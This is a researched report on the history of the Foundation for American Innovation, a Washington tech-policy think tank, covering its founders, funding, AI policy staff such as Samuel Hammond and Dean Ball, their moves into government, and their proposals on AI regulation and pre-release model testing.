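# The Foundation for American Innovation: its leaders, its AI policy staff and their moves into and out of government

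## From Lincoln Network to the Foundation for American Innovation, 2014 to 2023

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) is a right-of-center think tank in Washington, D.C., that works on technology policy. It began in Silicon Valley as Lincoln Labs, later became Lincoln Network, and took its present name in April 2023. FAI says on its *About* page that its purpose is to bring innovators and policymakers closer together. Artificial intelligence is one of the six fields it works in. It is a 501(c)(3) nonprofit, the US tax category for charities, so donations to it are tax-deductible.

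A think tank pays people to study public policy and argue for changes in it. It cannot make policy itself, so it tries to persuade the people who do. Its researchers publish papers and newspaper articles, testify before congressional committees and brief legislators' aides, and some later take government jobs. Cato Unbound's *Congress's Tech Policy Knowledge Gap* (2019) contrasts think tanks with a technology office that Congress used to have, which set out the pros and cons of different policies but did not tell legislators which ones to support. Zach Graves, who now runs FAI, said in Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Dumb on Tech*, "Think tanks have donors and ideologies," and called the quality of their work very inconsistent.

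When someone "from FAI" joins the government, FAI may be losing a full-time researcher or only an unpaid board member. Staff draw a salary and do the daily work. Fellows are researchers who publish under their own names, and a senior fellow may be a full-time employee. A non-resident fellow usually has a main job elsewhere. Jon Askonas was teaching politics at the Catholic University of America when he took that title, according to Lincoln Network's *Lincoln Welcomes New Senior Fellows* (2022). Board members oversee the organization, generally without pay. The 2024 tax filing, available through ProPublica's *The Foundation For American Innovation*, lists $254,749 in pay for the executive director and zero for every board member.

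### Lincoln Labs

Garrett Johnson, Aaron Ginn and Chris Abrams started Lincoln Labs to find conservatives and libertarians working in Silicon Valley and connect them with one another and with Republican politics. Johnson had worked for Governor Jeb Bush of Florida and Senator Richard Lugar of Indiana and then co-founded a startup called SendHub, according to *What Exactly Is a 'Conservatarian'?* (Roller, 2014). Ginn had worked on Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign. He and Abrams had both worked at StumbleUpon, a web company, according to PandoDaily. In HuffPost's *Silicon Valley Conservatives Plan A Netroots For The Right*, Johnson recalled that he and Ginn knew there were others like them but couldn't find a meet-up group, so they started one and ran it in their spare time.

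FAI gives its founding year as 2014, but evidence from the time points to 2013. In *Republican Reboot* (2014), the three founders, Ginn, Abrams and Johnson, wrote that they had founded Lincoln Labs the year before. Kopytoff (2014) gave the same date in *Silicon Valley's conservatives try to up their game*, a report for Fortune. The group also held hackathons, short contests in which programmers build a working prototype, in San Francisco, Miami, Chicago and Redmond during 2013. In his letter of December 2021, Johnson referred to eight years of work, which also implies a 2013 start. Perhaps FAI counts from its legal incorporation or its first conference. The earliest tax filing in ProPublica's database is for 2015, which doesn't settle the question. The safest reading is that an informal group formed in 2013 and that 2014 is the official founding year.

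The founders had a practical grievance as well as a social one. Romney's campaign had built an app to get supporters to the polls, and it crashed repeatedly on Election Day. Ginn told Kopytoff that the campaign had plenty of smart people, but its managers did not know how to build a product or manage engineers. Lincoln Labs was meant to recruit the engineers. Its first big event was Reboot, a conference in San Francisco in July 2014 with Senator Rand Paul as the main attraction and a $10,000 hackathon prize. About 200 people came, many of them panelists, sponsors or journalists. Ginn and his colleagues claimed a larger following of over 3,000 "conservatarian" (conservative and libertarian) technologists in a national database. Nobody at the conference had a clear answer to how the evangelicals and small-government purists among them would get along.

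Most of the early money came from Generation Opportunity, which got much of its own funding from a conservative organization with ties to the businessmen Charles and David Koch. Google and Microsoft also sponsored the conference. Kopytoff said they did so because they wanted allies in both parties.

By February 2015 the group was working directly with congressional staff. *Lincoln Labs' Reboot Congress* (2015) describes "office hours" at the group's Reboot Congress conference, which paired developers with staff to sketch solutions on a whiteboard. Over the next few years, under its second name, Lincoln Network, the group grew from a hobby into an organization, hiring its first full-time employees in 2016, The Washington Times (2020) reported. By 2020 it was also holding quarterly invitation-only meetings in Menlo Park for right-leaning engineers and activists. Its revenue rose from about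 $566,000 in 2015 to $2.8 million in 2018. One of its ventures, Deployed, let conservative organizations hire programmers to work in their spare time.

Abrams is listed as a director in the 2018 tax filing but does not appear in the 2019 one. The Washington Examiner's *How Conservatives Survive in Silicon Valley*, a profile from Donald Trump's first term, names only Ginn and Johnson as founders.

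### Zach Graves and expertise in Congress

Lincoln's next leader, Zach Graves, came from Washington and had a background in communications rather than engineering or law. He has a bachelor's degree in philosophy and a master's in aesthetics and politics. At the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he managed new media, which included social media accounts, online advertising and outreach to bloggers. R Street, a free-market think tank that was building up its staff, hired him on May 1, 2013 for the new post of director of digital marketing, according to the R Street Institute's *R Street hires Zach Graves to serve as digital marketing director* (2013). He then moved into research there. R Street's *Zach Graves* page credits him with founding its technology and innovation department, which he later directed.

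He joined Lincoln between spring and early autumn 2018. On April 17 he testified to a House subcommittee as R Street's director of technology and innovation policy. By September 25, when R Street published Graves's *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress* (2018), he was Lincoln's head of policy. Lincoln Network also dates its policy team to 2018, so he seems to have joined it at or near its start.

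He brought with him a focus on Congress's lack of scientific and technical expertise. From 1972 to 1995 Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), whose scientists and engineers wrote long original reports on new technologies. Republicans won both chambers in 1994 on a platform that included cutting Congress's own budget first, and they ended the office's funding, then $22 million a year. The law that created the office is still in force, so Congress could bring it back just by funding it.

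In January 2018 Graves and his R Street colleague Kevin Kosar published *Bring in the nerds*, which called for that revival as the only way for Congress to catch up. Three months later, in his *Testimony before the U.S. House of Representatives* (2018), Graves asked a House subcommittee only for a study of what a modern version of the office would need, not yet for its return. He argued that Congress must rule on questions it cannot judge unaided, and that the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' queries, mostly summarizes existing research. Without researchers of its own, he said, Congress has to take the word of federal agencies, interest groups and lobbyists. He added, for an audience of budget-cutters, that the old office had more than paid for itself, since its advice on computer purchasing at the Social Security Administration alone had saved $368 million.

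Artificial intelligence was a minor part of that testimony, which listed machine learning last among several hard problems, after driverless cars and antibiotic resistance. Harsha interviewed Graves in *Convincing Congress to Remove its Tech Policy Blinders* for Harvard's Ash Center, where Graves held a fellowship in 2019. Graves talked mostly about staffing. Congressional support agencies had lost about 40 percent of their staff since 1989, and committees about 38 percent. He thought a new technology office would help, but would not be enough without more expert staff everywhere else.

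Congress acted in part. Its budget for the 2019 fiscal year paid for a study by the National Academy of Public Administration, one of the bodies Graves had suggested, and provided for a larger technology assessment program at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. The GAO turned that program into a full team for science and technology. Graves probably had some influence, but it is unclear how much would have happened without him. When he returned to the subcommittee, now representing Lincoln, to give his *Testimony before the U.S. House of Representatives* (2019), he credited a bipartisan effort that had begun inside the subcommittee. He had also worked as part of a coalition of more than 40 organizations, which he had helped to form.

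That second testimony is more technical. He argued that reviving the old office was mainly a political problem, while the GAO's difficulty was institutional, because an agency built to audit past spending could hinder technology assessment, which has to look ahead. He wanted the new team to have an outside advisory council, borrow specialists for single projects, and write reports that compared policy options, as the old office's reports had.

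His own team grew at the same time. Lincoln announced two hires in March 2019, a lawyer and a communications director, and in October it hired Dan Lips as director of cyber and national security policy, reporting to Graves. Lips had spent eight years on the staff of the Senate's homeland security committee and had earlier been an FBI analyst, according to Lincoln Network (2019). Lincoln's account of its 2020 funding lists a policy team of seven and a budget of $2.7 million for the year, 56 percent from foundations and 27 percent from corporations. At least one funder outside the conservative world paid specifically for the congressional work. The Hewlett Foundation's *Foundation for American Innovation* page records a two-year, $100,000 grant in October 2021 and cites Lincoln's efforts to build expertise in the legislative branch as the reason.

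### The handover and the new name

On December 12, 2021, Johnson announced that he would stop running Lincoln day to day. In Lincoln Network's *A Letter from Lincoln's Founders Announcing the New Leadership Team* (2021), he wrote that he would become chairman of the board and Ginn would join him on it while the two started a venture-backed technology company. Graves moved up from head of policy to executive director, and Grace Meyer, who had led fundraising, became chief operating officer. Lips succeeded Graves as head of policy and was signing the team's quarterly letter under that title by April 5, 2022.

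Johnson did not name the company, but it was almost certainly Hydra Host, a cloud-computing business. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Aaron Ginn* page lists Ginn as co-founder and chief executive of Hydra Host, and The Org's *Garrett Johnson*, a weaker source, states that Johnson co-founded it in 2021.

The tax filings largely support the change of roles. Johnson's pay from Lincoln dropped from about $211,000 in 2021 to $36,000 in 2022 and then to nothing. Ginn, however, had last appeared as president in the 2018 filing. In 2020 and 2021 he was already a non-voting board member, and a related organization paid him about $270,000 a year. So the real transfer of power in 2021 was from Johnson to Graves, which moved the top job from a California startup founder to a Washington policy specialist.

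Johnson wrote that Lincoln had never been stronger financially. The 2021 figures support that claim, with revenue of $4.4 million and a surplus of $1.1 million. In Graves's first year, revenue fell to $3.9 million, and Lincoln spent about $414,000 more than it took in.

In early 2022, in one of his first decisions, he adopted what Lincoln called an open voice policy. Lincoln Network's *Lincoln Policy Quarterly Activities Update, Q1 2022* (2022) explains that staff and fellows may hold their own views and disagree with each other in public as long as they stay within the organization's work, values and mission. FAI still has the rule and generally takes no position as an institution, so the views its people publish on a bill are usually their own.

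The research under Graves and Lips ranged from Chinese purchases of American farmland to the rules of the House of Representatives. In Lincoln Network's *Quarterly Activities Update Q4 2022*, Graves wrote that a provision in the annual defense law, meant to make Congress pay more attention to the GAO's advice on saving money, was based on Lips's research and his own testimony. This claim is specific and plausible, given how long the two had been writing about the GAO. Some other claims in the letter have a much weaker connection to Lincoln's work. For instance, a Lincoln fellow had called for the TikTok ban on government devices that Congress passed, but so had many other people.

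That letter also mentions AI briefly. Deepesh Chaudhari, a senior fellow, had written short pieces on how Congress might anticipate AI risks and on AI chip smuggling. Lincoln had also co-hosted a contest to encourage research on tracing the origins of AI models.

Lincoln Network became the Foundation for American Innovation on April 25, 2023. In *Lincoln Network Becomes the Foundation for American Innovation*, Graves and Johnson (2023) explained each word of the new name. "Foundation" replaced "Network" because the group no longer existed mainly to introduce Washington to Silicon Valley at events. It now had a research team and a software team, Labs, which built tools such as a school finder for parents. (Despite the name, FAI relies on grants from foundations rather than making them.) "American" stood for optimism about the country at a time of authoritarian governments abroad and pessimism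 at home. "Innovation" covered government as well as technology. In *FAI's 2022 Annual Report* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), published a day earlier, Graves said that "Network" had been the right word when they started out, but that the organization had outgrown it.

Graves remained executive director and later became president and CEO. He and Johnson promised that the renamed research team would work on government modernization, research and development in breakthrough technologies, and competition with China. They did not mention artificial intelligence, although the economist Samuel Hammond first appeared on FAI's payroll that same year, 2023.

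## The first AI policy staff, from 2023

Hammond joined as senior economist in the first quarter of 2023, shortly before the name change. Lincoln Network's *Quarterly Activities Update, Q1 2023* (2023) lists him as one of three new arrivals. He came from the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank, where he had directed social policy and studied how social insurance can work alongside free markets. Lincoln Network's announcement, *Lincoln Welcomes Samuel Hammond as Senior Economist*, lists his new policy areas as disruptive technologies, research and development, industrial policy, high-skilled immigration and state capacity, meaning a government's ability to carry out its decisions. It mentions AI only as an example of a disruptive technology.

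FAI dates its AI program to April 2023, soon after Hammond arrived. Until then AI had been a side interest for several people. Graves had just co-written an essay on how Congress might use AI tools, and Chaudhari, who had written about AI risks in 2022, had left by July 2023. Hammond made AI his main subject. In May he called in Politico for a "Manhattan Project" for AI safety, after the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. He wrote in FAI's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) that, over two years, users of the forecasting site Metaculus had moved their predicted date for "weak" artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match a typical college graduate at most tasks, from about 2040 to 2026.

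### "AI and Leviathan"

Between August 23 and September 11, 2023, Hammond published three essays in his newsletter, Second Best, on why he thought this mattered for government. FAI republished them as *AI and Leviathan* (2023). Leviathan was the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for a state strong enough to stop its subjects from fighting one another.

He thought people who worry about AI were neglecting what it would do to institutions. They usually ask about its direct effects, he wrote, such as whether it will take jobs or escape human control. Twenty years earlier, discussions of internet safety had focused on identity theft and child exploitation, but the internet went on to help bring down governments in the Arab Spring.

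Hammond began with a thought experiment about cheap glasses that let anyone see through walls and clothes. People could give up on privacy, or they could wear lead underwear and rebuild their houses, or the government could ban the glasses and inspect everybody's eyewear. An agreement not to use them would not hold, because each person is better off with a pair whatever the others do. He called this "barely a metaphor" for AI, which finds information in data that used to be useless. It can identify people by their walk and work out what someone is typing from the sound. He expected few people to misuse such powers, but a few might be enough to change life for everyone, as nineteen hijackers changed air travel. He feared that more and more shared spaces would be run like airports.

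In the second essay, Hammond applied the economics of transaction costs to governments. Transaction costs are the costs of finding things out, striking bargains and checking that people keep them. The economist Ronald Coase used them to explain why companies exist. Employing people is often cheaper than hiring and supervising contractors. Hammond cited research by Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who found that the US federal bureaucracy grew in the nineteenth century partly because railroads and telegraphs made distant officials easier to monitor. If AI cuts transaction costs dramatically, the workable size and shape of a government will also change, possibly faster than the government can adapt.

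Hammond warned that a state might monopolize AI and watch everyone, becoming the "AI Leviathan" of the title, or might wither while private organizations took over its work. He thought Western governments were more likely to weaken, because constitutional rights restrain the state much more than they restrain companies. If AI produced a nearly perfect lie detector, for example, a defendant could refuse the test under the Fifth Amendment, but an employer could secretly record an employee's face and run the test anyway, and the law against it would be almost impossible to enforce. On this view, free societies live in what the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson call a "narrow corridor", where the state can protect people and society can still restrain the state.

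The third essay forecasts what happens if the US government hardly changes. Private schools, gated communities and commercial arbitrators replace public services during the 2030s, while regulators lose track of the economy. By the 2040s the country has fragmented into small jurisdictions, and engineers in California are about to switch on a superintelligence that nobody has the power to stop. Hammond presented the timeline as informed speculation, useful for planning. His one firm conclusion was that the order of AI risks matters, because even if AI's intermediate stages kill nobody, they may wreck the institutions that people will need when a more dangerous stage comes.

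One serious objection comes from public choice theory, the branch of economics that treats officials and lobbies as self-interested. Agencies and licensed professions want to protect themselves and often have the legal power to do so, which could hold AI back for decades. Public choice was a listed topic when Hammond discussed the essays on *AI and State Capacity*, a podcast episode from TechFreedom, a Washington technology policy group. He had already answered the objection in the third essay with the example of taxis. Every city had its own taxi rules, and resistance to ride-sharing apps was often violent, yet in markets like New York taxis' share of trips fell from about 90 percent to about 10 percent in five years. He expected the same to happen in medicine and law.

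The taxi example shows that a popular service can overwhelm a city regulator. It is weaker evidence about a national regulator such as the Food and Drug Administration, which can keep a drug off the market. Hammond himself forecasts that new drugs will be stuck in the agency's queue in the 2030s, while gray markets and state laws develop around it, so he might concede part of this point.

He promised a fourth essay on how democracies could avoid both outcomes. He later returned to the problem with two co-authors in *AGI, governments, and free societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025), which uses the same corridor and calls its two sides the "despotic" and the "absent" Leviathan.

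### Rules for the largest models

Earlier that summer, Hammond had sent practical recommendations to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president and had asked for ideas for a national AI strategy. In his July 8 reply, *Developing a National AI Strategy* (2023), he wrote that the strategy should address three dimensions of AI safety: the risks of powerful general systems, US leadership over foreign adversaries, and the failure of institutions to adapt.

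He proposed a threshold for the most powerful systems, based on computing power. Any organization that wanted to train a model with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic, would have to register the training run beforehand with a federal agency, which would oversee outside safety audits. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was estimated to have used about a tenth of that figure, so the rule would have exempted existing models and applied to the next generation. He suggested that the agency might also inspect companies' security, move sensitive research into secure facilities, and make rivals share safety information where competition law would normally forbid it. If AGI came close, the leading laboratories might need to join a single research venture.

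This plan is slightly at odds with his pessimism about government, since the agency would need the competence he expected Washington to lack. He answered that only a handful of companies could afford to train such models, so regulators would have few to watch, at least for a while. By his figures, GPT-4 had cost over $100 million, and the next big step would cost at least ten times as much.

The foreign adversary he mainly had in mind was China. He wanted more resources for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls. He also wanted limits built into advanced chips and export controls on the weights of advanced models (the numbers that make up a trained model). But he opposed cutting Chinese companies off from American cloud computing. He reasoned that if they trained their models on servers in the United States, American law would apply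 to them, and China's cloud industry might have fewer customers.

Hammond's broadest recommendations were about institutions. He wanted Congress to reconsider everything from social insurance to the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules. He thought this would require more legislation than at any time since the New Deal, and therefore a Congress with much more technical expertise. Graves had been asking for that expertise since 2018, for other reasons. This was FAI's longest-running policy campaign, and Hammond's AI work gave it a new and more urgent justification.

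Hammond knew the usual free-market arguments against most rules for large models, including warnings about licensing, a defense of open-source software and trust in competition to solve other problems. He had been an anarchist as a teenager, and in 2015 he moved from rural Canada to Washington for a fellowship at the Mercatus Center, which is popular with libertarians. He changed his mind after concluding that individual rights had historically depended on strong central governments, and that weakening the state would not necessarily make anyone freer.

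He still believed in technology, though, and rejected a pause in AI development. He wanted defensive uses of AI to speed up and the strictest rules not to apply to systems already in use. "Common Sense on AI", which he wrote in 2023 with Jon Askonas, divides AI progress along two axes. "Vertical" progress means building ever larger models, and the two men wanted the government to approve large training runs in advance and stop powerful models from becoming open source. "Horizontal" progress means spreading existing models through the economy, which they thought regulators should mostly leave alone.

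*Common Sense on AI*, published in American Affairs, also attacked some of the remedies that safety advocates had proposed. It presented a world authority with the power to halt AI development as a more likely catastrophe than the superintelligence it was meant to prevent. It expressed doubt about the most extreme scenarios, partly because so many important systems still run by hand, on old equipment. That observation also somewhat weakens the argument of *AI and Leviathan*, because offices that still work on paper may be slow to feel the effects of AI.

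Askonas had been a non-resident senior fellow since May 2022 and wrote mostly about how technology changes politics and culture. His series for The New Atlantis, "Reality: A Post-Mortem", is about the loss of a shared sense of what is true. He spoke to Senate staff about AI regulation on a panel with the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The AI policy writer Dean Ball introduced him on Understanding AI as one of the most "plugged in" technology-minded conservatives in Washington.

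The new work attracted a new kind of funder, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker concerned with the risks of advanced AI. In June 2023 it gave FAI $552,500, about a seventh of Lincoln's 2022 revenue, for research and advocacy to improve AI safety. Hammond had published his Politico essay the month before, so the grant probably rewarded views he already held. Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation — Exit Grant* records a second award, of $423,500, in July 2024. Open Philanthropy uses the term "exit grant" for operating money it provides as its support ends.

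It is hard to say how much influence Hammond had by then. In *FAI's 2023 Annual Report* (2024), Graves wrote that Hammond's arrival had helped the policy team take "a leading role in shaping the future of AI", which is a large claim for one economist's first year. His documented achievements are more modest. Politico's technology newsletter covered the Leviathan essays, and Hammond gave a presentation on AI to congressional staff. On December 6, 2023, he testified to a House subcommittee about the White House's AI policy. *Written Testimony of Samuel Hammond* (2023) describes his field as the "second order effects" of AI on institutions. He had also asked Congress to fund the export-control bureau, and House Republicans then spared it an expected cut, but others had wanted that too.

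There is better evidence that Hammond's ideas reached people outside the political right. Aza Raskin interviewed him for the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the technology industry, and said that his colleague Tristan Harris had borrowed from one of Hammond's talks for a TED talk. Raskin added that Hammond had borrowed from theirs. Hammond now directs FAI's AI policy work and is its chief economist.

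### Luke Hogg and the open internet

Luke Hogg was already at Lincoln when Hammond arrived, and his views were closer to conventional free-market ones. He had been federal affairs manager at FreedomWorks, a conservative and libertarian advocacy group, where he worked on blockchain and internet governance. His first title at Lincoln seems to have been policy manager, as given in PYMNTS's *Luke Hogg*. He was director of outreach by late 2022 and still held that title in March 2024, according to RealClearBooks' *Luke Hogg*. He then became director of technology policy, the position listed in Just Security's *Luke Hogg*, and later a senior fellow. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Luke Hogg* also lists a visiting fellowship at George Mason University's National Security Institute.

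Hogg's main subject has been the open internet. In a late 2022 paper he defended "adversarial interoperability", building a product that works with a dominant platform without the platform's permission. Some companies had used the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, to discourage such products, and Hogg wanted Congress to amend it so that newcomers could compete. He has also criticized regulators, and in 2023 he accused the European Union of using its privacy and digital-market rules to punish successful American companies.

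Hogg took a similar approach to AI. Early in 2023 he published an article on how it could make government more democratic. In a later essay, listed on Reason's *Luke Hogg* page, he argued that efforts to censor, regulate and control generative AI threatened the American tradition of open debate. Hammond and Askonas, by contrast, wanted regulation to keep the most powerful models from becoming open source. The two positions are partly compatible, because Hogg was defending speech and Hammond was worried about what the largest models might be able to do. Still, a legislator could have heard rather different advice from the two of them, which FAI's open voice policy allows.

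Graves took the lead on copyright. In the third quarter of 2023 he helped write, and signed, a coalition letter to Congress opposing new copyright laws for AI. The signatories argued that existing doctrine had handled many new technologies and could address creators' legitimate complaints about AI. Their position suits AI developers, but it also follows from the preference for open systems in Hogg's work.

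### Thomas Hochman, Emmet Penney and energy

Thomas Hochman rose further than anyone else who joined at this time. FAI hired him in the third quarter of 2023 as a research associate to help with papers and podcasts. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Quarterly Activities Update, Q3 2023* (2023) announced his hiring alongside that of a more prominent recruit, the former National Security Council official Alexei Bulazel. Evan Swarztrauber, a senior advisor who also wrote on broadband policy, had launched FAI's podcast, The Dynamist, earlier that year, and interviewed people from other think tanks and colleagues such as Askonas on it. Michael Kratsios, a former US chief technology officer, had joined the board in May.

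Hochman next became director of infrastructure policy, the title listed in CNAS's *Thomas Hochman*, and by March 2026 he was directing energy and infrastructure policy. He specialized in permits and testified to Congress as an expert witness on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it, a process that can take years. He also worked on Clean Water Act permits and on a report with the National Association of Manufacturers about how permitting delays hold up factories.

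Most of this work was not directly about AI, but data centers use a great deal of electricity, and new power plants and transmission lines need permits before construction. The rules Hochman worked on affect how quickly that power becomes available. In the third Leviathan essay, Hammond had predicted that around 2030 energy and capital would be the limiting factors and companies would not be able to build data centers fast enough.

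The Foundation for American Innovation's *Thomas Hochman* (2026) credits Hochman with contributing to permitting legislation, executive orders, agency guidance and changes to energy tax credits. It does not name them, so the claim is hard to check. Many others supported permitting reform, including the manufacturers he worked with.

On July 8, 2026, FAI announced that Emmet Penney would take over the program and that Hochman would become a non-resident senior fellow, but it did not say where Hochman was going. Penney had joined as a senior fellow in early 2025 after editing Grid Brief, a publication about the power grid, and he writes a newsletter called Nuclear Barbarians. His interests are narrower than Hochman's and focus more on nuclear power. According to FAI's *Emmet Penney to Lead FAI's Energy & Infrastructure Program* (2026), he has worked on reforming nuclear regulation and on the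 case for building American reactors as a fleet instead of one at a time. He also advises FAI Action, FAI's legally separate sister organization for lobbying.

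## Moves into government, back to FAI and on to OpenAI, 2025 to 2026

Michael Kratsios and Alexei Bulazel joined FAI in 2023 and went to work in the White House in 2025. Neither had been a full-time researcher, so their departures had little effect on FAI's daily work.

Kratsios, US chief technology officer in the first Trump administration, joined FAI's board in May 2023 with Kmele Foster of the media company Freethink and Tamara Winter of the publisher Stripe Press, according to FAI's *Quarterly Activities Update, Q2 2023* (2023). That summer, Kratsios and FAI researcher Lars Erik Schönander wrote a Newsweek article about Chinese-made cranes at American ports. In 2025 he became director of OSTP. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that tracks corporate influence on the executive branch, calls him a former board member but doesn't give the date he left. He presumably stepped down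 when he took office or shortly before.

Bulazel was a director for cyber policy at the National Security Council in 2020 and 2021. He then worked mainly as a security architect at Oracle until 2025, according to Seldon's *Alexei Bulazel Rejoins National Security Council in Senior Cyber Role*. At FAI he was first a senior advisor and later a non-resident senior fellow. He returned to the council as special assistant to the president and senior director for cyber, its top cybersecurity post. He was in the job by May 1, 2025, when he told a conference in San Francisco that the United States could "punch back" at foreign hackers. Defense One's *Top NSC official wants to normalize offensive hacking* (2025) describes this as his first major discussion in the role.

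The Revolving Door Project names three other people with FAI ties who entered the administration. Jon Askonas, Hammond's co-author on "Common Sense on AI", joined the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, which advises Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Seth Newkirk had been in Policy Hackers, FAI's year-long fellowship for technology workers who want to learn how policy is made. He worked in the White House personnel office and then became a senior advisor in the State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats.

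The third, Sophia Brown-Heidenreich, was probably the biggest loss to FAI's daily work. She joined as director of policy programs in the second quarter of 2025, according to FAI's *Quarterly Update, Q2 2025* (2025), and was director of AI policy by early 2026. She then left for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced AI models, where she is a senior advisor. FAI's letter on the first quarter of 2026 still listed her as director of AI policy (FAI, 2026), but the next letter listed Hammond in that role.

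### Dean Ball at the White House

Dean Ball went from FAI to the White House, back to FAI and on to OpenAI in about fifteen months. Before he worked on AI, he was senior program manager for a project on state and local government at Stanford's Hoover Institution, and he has written about urban infrastructure and prisoner re-entry. He then became a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, working on AI, and built a following with his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. The Federation of American Scientists' *Dean Ball* page lists him as a Mercatus research fellow and an FAI non-resident senior fellow at the same time. Dille, reporting for the trade publication MeriTalk, calls this first period at FAI a short stint.

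In mid-April 2025 Ball joined OSTP as senior policy advisor for AI and emerging technology. The Revolving Door Project says Kratsios got him the job. If so, a recent FAI board member recruited an FAI fellow. But Ball was already a well-known writer on AI, so Kratsios may not have needed FAI to find him.

His main task was the AI Action Plan, which the White House released on July 23, 2025. FAI credited him with "a key role" in it, the Revolving Door Project calls him its primary author, and *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a podcast interview from The Cognitive Revolution, calls him the "primary staff drafter". The podcast's phrase is probably the most exact, since a staff drafter writes text that more senior officials have to approve. The Revolving Door Project also calls him the primary architect of two executive orders, one to speed up permits for data centers and one to promote exports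 of American AI. He says he worked with colleagues on a third, about political bias in AI systems the government buys.

A year later Ball was fairly critical of the plan. He told The Cognitive Revolution that it read more like three dozen objectives than one strategy, and that he had run out of time for the detailed examples he cared about, such as record-keeping in hospitals. He estimated that the government had carried out 30 to 40 percent of what he had hoped for. He thought the worst departure from the plan's spirit was the government's decision to put export controls on the most advanced models with about 90 minutes' notice. Foreign partners had told him they feared this kind of move.

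Ball left OSTP on August 11, 2025, after less than four months, and FAI announced the same day that he was returning as a senior fellow. FAI's *Dean Ball to join FAI as Senior Fellow* (2025) lists his subjects as AI policy and new ways of governing emerging technologies. On X, Kratsios wrote that the administration was "all the more fortunate" to have him outside government helping to carry out the president's vision.

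He proved a less dependable ally than that suggests. In early 2026, after the Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense) declared the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk, he became one of the most quoted critics of the decision. He later said he would have resigned over it had he still been in the administration. The appointment brought FAI's AI work more press attention than it had received before. FAI's letter for that quarter lists appearances on The Ezra Klein Show and CNN, and interviews in The Atlantic and Bloomberg.

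### His two main proposals

On October 2, 2025, Ball published a draft federal law in *Be It Enacted*. Its purpose was to preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject. It would bar states for three years from passing laws aimed at AI developers in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure requirements and mental health. General laws on matters such as fraud, privacy and civil rights would still apply to AI, as would the common law, under which people can sue for harm.

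In return, the developers that spend the most on AI research would have to disclose how they test for and reduce severe risks. Those with the most users would have to publish a "model specification", which sets out how the company wants its model to behave, including any political constraints or changes for children. Ball used separate thresholds because a company can meet one without the other. A popular companion-chatbot company may do little advanced research, while Safe Superintelligence, a startup that plans to release nothing until it has built superintelligence, has no product for a specification to describe. He acknowledged that the safety disclosures built on a California law that many large companies had ended up supporting.

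His second proposal, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026), appeared in Lawfare on May 5, 2026. Anthropic had held back a model called Mythos from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and The New York Times had reported that the administration might require government review of such models. Ball and Frazier doubted that the president could order such a review. The most likely legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government put its own contracts first, pay companies to make critical goods and collect information about industry. They argued that none of these powers clearly covers forcing a company to hand over a model.

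Ball and Frazier suggested a voluntary system using powers that agencies already had. A company with a model that could do something materially new would give it to CAISI two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found a serious threat to targets such as power grids or election offices, it would tell CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. If CISA's director judged that a significant incident was likely and imminent, the agency could draw on an existing emergency fund to help the people at risk. Ball and Frazier thought companies would agree because nobody wants the blame for an attack that a test might have prevented, and because volunteering was the best way to avoid a mandate.

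That last point makes the system less voluntary than it sounds, because a company that cooperates to avoid something worse is responding to pressure. Ball soon complained about this kind of pressure.

### Ball's proposals and the policies of 2026

In its letter on the second quarter of 2026, FAI linked several new federal policies to Ball's work. It said that an executive order on model testing "reflects the case Dean has made", that new CAISI agreements deliver on "what Dean urged", and that a draft bill in Congress was "structured like" his own. FAI mostly claims only a resemblance, but these statements appear under the heading "Impact", and a donor could easily conclude that Ball caused the policies.

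President Trump signed the executive order on June 2, four weeks after the Lawfare article. It allows developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it rules out mandatory licensing. Both provisions are close to what Ball and Frazier wanted, but the two were responding to a plan that already existed. Three days after their article, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026) discussed how Mythos had changed the administration's attitude to AI risk. The text did become milder, as a draft from May had allowed for 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. But Trump's own concerns are a simpler explanation for that change than the Lawfare article. He had postponed a signing ceremony in May because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, as O'Brien (2026) reported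 for the Associated Press in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*.

Ball and Frazier also wanted CAISI to run the tests, using evaluations that anyone could read, a point Ball cares about a great deal. The order departs from their proposal by relying on classified benchmarks that the National Security Agency administers, as the law firm Ropes & Gray explains in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). In the podcast interview, Ball said officials could end up testing models that the public does not know exist against standards that nobody may disclose.

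Later in June, Ball wrote in an essay called "What Should Be Done" that the order had created "a de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime". By then the government had cut off public access to Anthropic's newest model, and OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of users at the government's request, according to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*. FAI was counting the order as a success for Ball's ideas, although Ball thought it had gone badly wrong.

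Ball has a stronger claim to have influenced the CAISI agreements, though it rests on his work in government. On May 5, the day the Lawfare article appeared, CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test models before release. The article cannot have caused agreements announced the same day, and Ball and Frazier themselves wrote that the leading companies were already giving CAISI access. FAI does not say when Ball first called for such agreements, so he may have done so earlier. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had renegotiated existing partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. Ball drafted much of that plan as a federal employee, so he probably deserves some credit for the agreements.

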